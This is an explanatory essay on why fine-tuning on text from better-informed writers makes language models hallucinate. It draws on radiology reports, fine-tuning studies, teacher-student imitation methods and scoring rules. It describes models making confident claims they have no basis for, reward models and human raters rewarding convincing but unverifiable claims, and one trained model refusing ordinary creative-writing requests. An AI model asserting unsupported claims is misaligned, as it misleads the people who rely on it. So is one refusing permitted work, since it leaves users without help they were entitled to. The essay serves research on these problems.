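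Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". When half the facts in the training set were unknown, the model trained this way answered only 58.7% of the test questions. It got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% when it answered every question. Across all the questions, correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%, and wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%.

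Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, ran the closest test of the averaging account. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. In one version, they arranged the data so that the correct answer to questions unfamiliar to the model was B half the time and C the other half. When tested on new questions, the model favoured the right letter if the subject matter was familiar. As the questions became less familiar, its probabilities moved towards 50% B and 50% C.

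This is the averaging that log loss rewards, with unfamiliar questions in place of unseen films.

In a second experiment, on trivia questions, the researchers labelled the unfamiliar training examples "I don't know". The model then gave that reply mainly to unfamiliar questions. When they put the same number of these labels on randomly chosen questions, the model gave the reply about equally often whether or not it knew the answer.

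### Guessing and forgetting

When a model gets a question wrong that it used to get right, it may have learned to guess, or training on new facts may have damaged its knowledge of old ones. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) gives evidence of damage. Fine-tuning a model on facts about new people quickly reduced its accuracy on people it already knew, before it had properly learned the new facts. Mixing the old facts into the training data only partly solved the problem. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that newly learned answers also become more likely in irrelevant contexts.

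Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested the two explanations against each other in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They taught a model a list of invented places and the country each belonged to. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes. If unfamiliar facts simply teach a model to guess, both kinds of name should do the same harm. With a million new facts, the model's accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points when the invented places had realistic names and by at most 4 when they had codes.

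The harm also grew gradually with resemblance. With 10,000 facts, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for two mixtures of names and codes, and 10.3 for realistic names. Keeping the model's output close to that of an earlier copy of itself cut the drop in accuracy in the main experiment from about 15 points to 2.

These results weaken the guessing explanation for lost knowledge, but they don't refute Schulman. Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model got the question right before fine-tuning. Schulman's example is about a film the model had never known about.

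Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, come closer to testing that. They split the answers in a set of crowd-written conversations into separate claims, then asked a small base model, Qwen3 4B, five questions about each claim to see whether the model could recall it. They built three training sets with the same prompts, each containing 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The sets differed in how many of the factual claims the model already knew. They then asked each trained model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

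| Known claims in the training answers | Refusals | Supported claims written | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the first refused often. This is probably because its training set paired unfamiliar material only with refusals, while the other two sets also paired it with confident claims. This fits the multiple-choice experiment, where training on data with half of the claims unknown did about as much damage as training on data with all of them unknown. That result suggests that removing only some of the unknown claims may achieve little.

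Training only on known claims led to roughly 60% fewer unsupported claims and 37% fewer supported ones than in the middle row. The comparison is imperfect because the training answers in the first set also contained more claims on average (16.5, against 13.8 and 12.6). In another test, a model that Becker and colleagues trained on answers stripped of unknown claims refused 30 of 541 ordinary instructions, mostly requests for creative writing.

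### How far the radiology case carries over

In radiology, the developer can check the archive to see which patients have an earlier film, and can either supply the film or mark it as absent. A language model may already know much of what the writer knew, but no record shows which parts it lacks, so researchers have to estimate them by questioning the model. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model runs to do this for one set of short questions.

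The two cases also differ in whether a model can learn the missing information. "Who founded Science of Mind?" has one answer, Ernest Holmes, and a model can learn it from more text. Whether an effusion has grown varies between patients whose current films look the same, so no amount of training on single films can teach a model to tell. The claim that better imitation doesn't help is therefore wrong for most factual questions, because a larger model that has learned more facts will have fewer gaps to fill.

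The model's behavior when it lacks an answer does carry over. It has learned from people who had the answer, so it writes as if it had one too. Gao's calculator example fits this case better than the missing film does, because the model and the human see the same question but differ in their ability to answer it.

A language model also has some internal sign of whether a question is familiar, which a single-image report writer lacks. Kang, Wallace and colleagues' trivia experiment worked because the model could connect "I don't know" with that sign. Models that accept earlier exams can use an empty input slot in the same way.

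The lesson applies in full when the writer had information about one particular case. A company might train a chatbot on its support staff's replies but leave out the customer accounts that the staff had on screen. The replies are full of sentences like "your refund went out on Tuesday", so the chatbot will learn to write them without any way of knowing about the refund. A larger chatbot will have the same problem.

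### Pretraining and scoring that rewards guessing

A rival explanation attributes less of hallucination to fine-tuning. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala presents theoretical work from 2025 with Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Eddie Zhang. They argue that pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text, already encourages hallucination, and that later training sustains it by penalising "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer.

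The argument about pretraining holds even if the training text contains no errors. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) make that assumption and define a model's hallucination error as the probability that its output is an error. Suppose the model has never seen a particular person's birthday and can't infer it. Log loss is lowest if the model gives each day of the year a probability of about 1/365, so a date it samples will be wrong 364 times out of 365. "I don't know" would be true, but biographies rarely contain those words, because the biographers looked the date up.

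In both accounts, training on accurate text from informed writers leads the model to produce false text. Schulman's account implies that developers should change the fine-tuning answers, while that of Kalai et al. implies that they should change the scoring.

If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model should always guess. If a wrong answer instead loses w points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above w/(1 + w). With w = 3, for example, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

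Kang, Wallace and colleagues tested two such rules with reinforcement learning. Under both, a correct answer scored 2 points and a wrong one scored −3. When declining to answer also scored −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, but when declining scored 0, it increasingly declined. A blind guess among four options scores −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0.

There is also evidence that the problem begins before fine-tuning. *How do language models learn facts?* found that confident errors appear as soon as a model starts to learn facts. In the study by Becker and colleagues, almost half the claims in the biographies were unsupported even when the fine-tuning answers contained only known claims. But changing those answers raised the number of refusals from 4 to 214. Pretraining seems to leave gaps in the model's knowledge, and later training strongly influences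 whether the model fills them with unsupported claims.

Becker and colleagues also tested an open model, OLMo 3 7B, after each of three stages of its later training. After supervised fine-tuning, it refused to write 9 of the 500 biographies, and 30.7% of its claims were supported. It refused 200 after preference training and 229 after reinforcement learning, when 51.8% of its claims were supported. It made slightly more supported claims after the last stage than after the first (4,860 against 4,638), so the extra refusals seem to have removed few true claims.

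### Restricting the teacher

Researchers who work on agents have tried to close the gap by changing what the teacher demonstrates. In *Better Than Your Teacher*, Choudhury and Sodhi (2024) let the teacher use hidden information but tell it not to reveal that information. They tested their method, LEAP, on a text-based game about household chores, including a task where the player has to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. The teacher, GPT-4o, could see where everything was, but the student, Llama 3 8B, could not. The teacher corrected the student's failed attempts and was prompted to give general advice, such as checking the places where mugs are usually kept.

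One round of corrections raised the student's success rate on new kinds of game from 65.7% to 91.0%. Choudhury and Sodhi then varied how much hidden information the teacher used. The student succeeded 73.1% of the time when the teacher used very little, 91% when it used a moderate amount, and 5.2%, far below the student's starting rate, when it used too much.

Their theory describes the same trade-off. In simplified form, it guarantees that

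student's score ≥ teacher's score − H(ε + γ)

Here ε is how far the teacher's choices are from the best choices possible with only the student's information, γ is the error left over from training, and H reflects how hard it is to recover from mistakes. Giving the teacher extra information raises its score but also raises ε.

*RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) restricts the teacher while it is still learning. The method aims for a teacher whose actions don't depend on its own view once the student's view is known, which is the condition under which I(Y;Z|X) is zero. It trains two networks to translate the teacher's and student's views of the same moment into a common code, and the teacher must act on that code alone. It also stops the teacher's rewards from influencing the code, because private information that helps the teacher would otherwise get back into it.

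In one example from Mammadov and colleagues, the teacher sees all the neighbouring cells in a grid, while the student sees only the three in front of it. An ordinary teacher never needs to turn and look around, so the student never learns to, but a teacher limited to the student's view has to turn. They report that RAIL beat strong alternatives across several simulated environments.

A hospital could ask radiologists to dictate new reports from the current film alone, instead of using an archive of old ones. The new reports would contain no comparisons with an earlier film and no suspicions based on one. Automatic editing can remove the comparisons from old reports but often leaves the suspicions.

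### Letting the learner find out

Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, keep the demonstrations as they are and change what the learner learns from them. In their main example, opening one of two doors reveals gold and adds 10 points, while opening the other reveals a tiger and deducts 100. Anyone can listen for the tiger first, for a one-point penalty, but the expert already knows where it is and so never listens. An imitator opens a door at random and scores −45 on average. Someone who listens first, and always hears correctly, scores 9 (ignoring a small discount for delay).

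Their method uses the demonstrations to infer what the experts wanted, which here was to get the gold and avoid the tiger. The developer has to estimate the penalty for listening, because no expert ever listened. The method then looks for the policy that does best given everything the learner is unsure about. The estimate doesn't need to be very accurate here, since listening is better than opening a door at random as long as the penalty is less than 55 points.

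A report-writing model would do the equivalent of listening by requesting the earlier film from the hospital archive. If it can't make such a request, it can't get the missing information by exploring.

### Rewarding outcomes and admissions of ignorance

The last approach is to let the model write and then score the result. Gao points out that a model with the wrong level of confidence earns less reward, so reinforcement learning pushes it towards the right one. Schulman proposes using demonstrations to teach the model how to express uncertainty, and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. Goldberg explains that the demonstrations have to come first because a model that never writes "I don't know" can never earn a reward for it.

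The second scoring rule of Kang, Wallace and colleagues would work well in the earlier effusion example. It gives 2 points for a correct claim, −3 for a false one and 0 for leaving the claim out. The best guess, "unchanged", was right for 40% of patients, so guessing would earn −1 point on average and the model would do better to leave the comparison out.

Each of these approaches needs something that a developer may not have.

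| Approach | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Remove claims the learner can't support | A test of which claims those are | The test misses some, or a conclusion rests on evidence that the editor removed |
| Have the teacher hide what it knows (LEAP) | A teacher that can correct the learner's own attempts | The advice still depends on the hidden information |
| Train the teacher on shared information (RAIL) | Matching views of the same situations, and a teacher that developers can train | The demonstrations already exist, or the shared information is too little for the task |
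| Infer the goal and explore (the Bayesian method) | A simulator and an estimate of what exploring costs | The learner has no way to look, or the estimate is badly wrong |
| Reward true claims and admissions of ignorance | A judge who can check the claims | The judge can't check them and rewards what sounds right |

The last failure matters most for current language models, because so much of their training depends on judges. According to The Decoder, Schulman warned that human raters often lack the information to verify a statement, and that training on their approval rewards what is convincing. A judge who sees only the current film can't tell whether "unchanged" is true. If the judge accepts such claims anyway, an invented comparison earns 2 points every time, and reinforcement learning will make the problem worse.

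Automatic judges have the same weakness. Kang, Wallace and colleagues trained a reward model, a network that scores answers, on biographies written by GPT-3.5. Some biographies contained true facts that had high scores but that the reward model could not check, so it learned to give unfamiliar claims high scores in general. They trained a second reward model on text from its own base model, Llama 2. The unfamiliar claims in that text were mostly false, so the second reward model learned to give such claims low scores.

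They then used each reward model to train a writing model. Before this training, 47% of the claims in its biographies were true. Training with the first reward model raised this to 53%, and training with the second raised it to 64%. For summaries of books and films, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%. So a reward model does less harm if it treats claims it can't check as false.

In radiology, the judge would need the earlier film. A developer who has that film will usually do better to give it to the model too.

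### Honest writers and false copies

As far as anyone knows, the radiologists in Boston were honest and mostly accurate. They had usually compared two films when they wrote "unchanged", but models trained to imitate their reports wrote the same word without having two films to compare. For AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, this means that training a model on honest demonstrations doesn't guarantee that the model will be honest.

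Whether a statement is honest depends on what evidence the speaker has. A model that copies an expert's statement does not thereby gain the expert's evidence. Even if a company hired careful experts and checked every demonstration for errors, the resulting model could still make claims it has no basis for. Better-informed experts can even make matters worse, as they did in the household game.

Goldberg writes that supervised training teaches the model to "lie", but this isn't deception in the usual sense. Deceiving someone means trying to make them believe something you think is false. A single-image model has no information about whether the heart has changed, so it has no contrary belief to hide. Log loss doesn't reward it for misleading the reader either, and it would write the same word if nobody were going to read the report. After MAIRA-2's developers trained it with an input that showed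 whether there was an earlier exam, it made far fewer comparisons when there was none, which would be surprising if it aimed to mislead.

The distinction becomes less clear when training rewards approval. If raters prefer reports with confident comparisons and can't check them, the model will keep making these claims partly because raters wrongly believe them, though this still doesn't require intent. Readers are misled in either case, so the distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Developers can address missing information by changing the model's inputs or training text, but if the judge rewards persuasion, they need a different judge.

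### The objection that this is an ordinary data mismatch

A sceptic could reply that none of this needs the language of alignment. The report writers had information that the training inputs lacked, and any engineer would fix that by making the two match. For radiology this is largely right. In LLM-RG4, rewriting the training reports to fit the inputs removed most unsupported content, and this required no new theory of honesty.

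But an ordinary fix requires knowing what information the model is missing. In chest X-rays, the mismatch was easy to see because the reports openly mention earlier films and the archive contains many of them. It still persisted for years, partly because the usual scores compare a model's reports with those of the same informed radiologists and can reward the model for inventing what they saw. The signs are much weaker in general conversation, where an answer looks the same whether the writer remembered a fact, looked it up or had a document open.

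People who write demonstrations for language models could list what they looked up or had in front of them, as the radiologists list the exams they consulted. Developers could then give the model that material or remove the claims that depend on it. These lists wouldn't cover facts the writers remembered, so developers would still have to question the model to find out whether it knows them.
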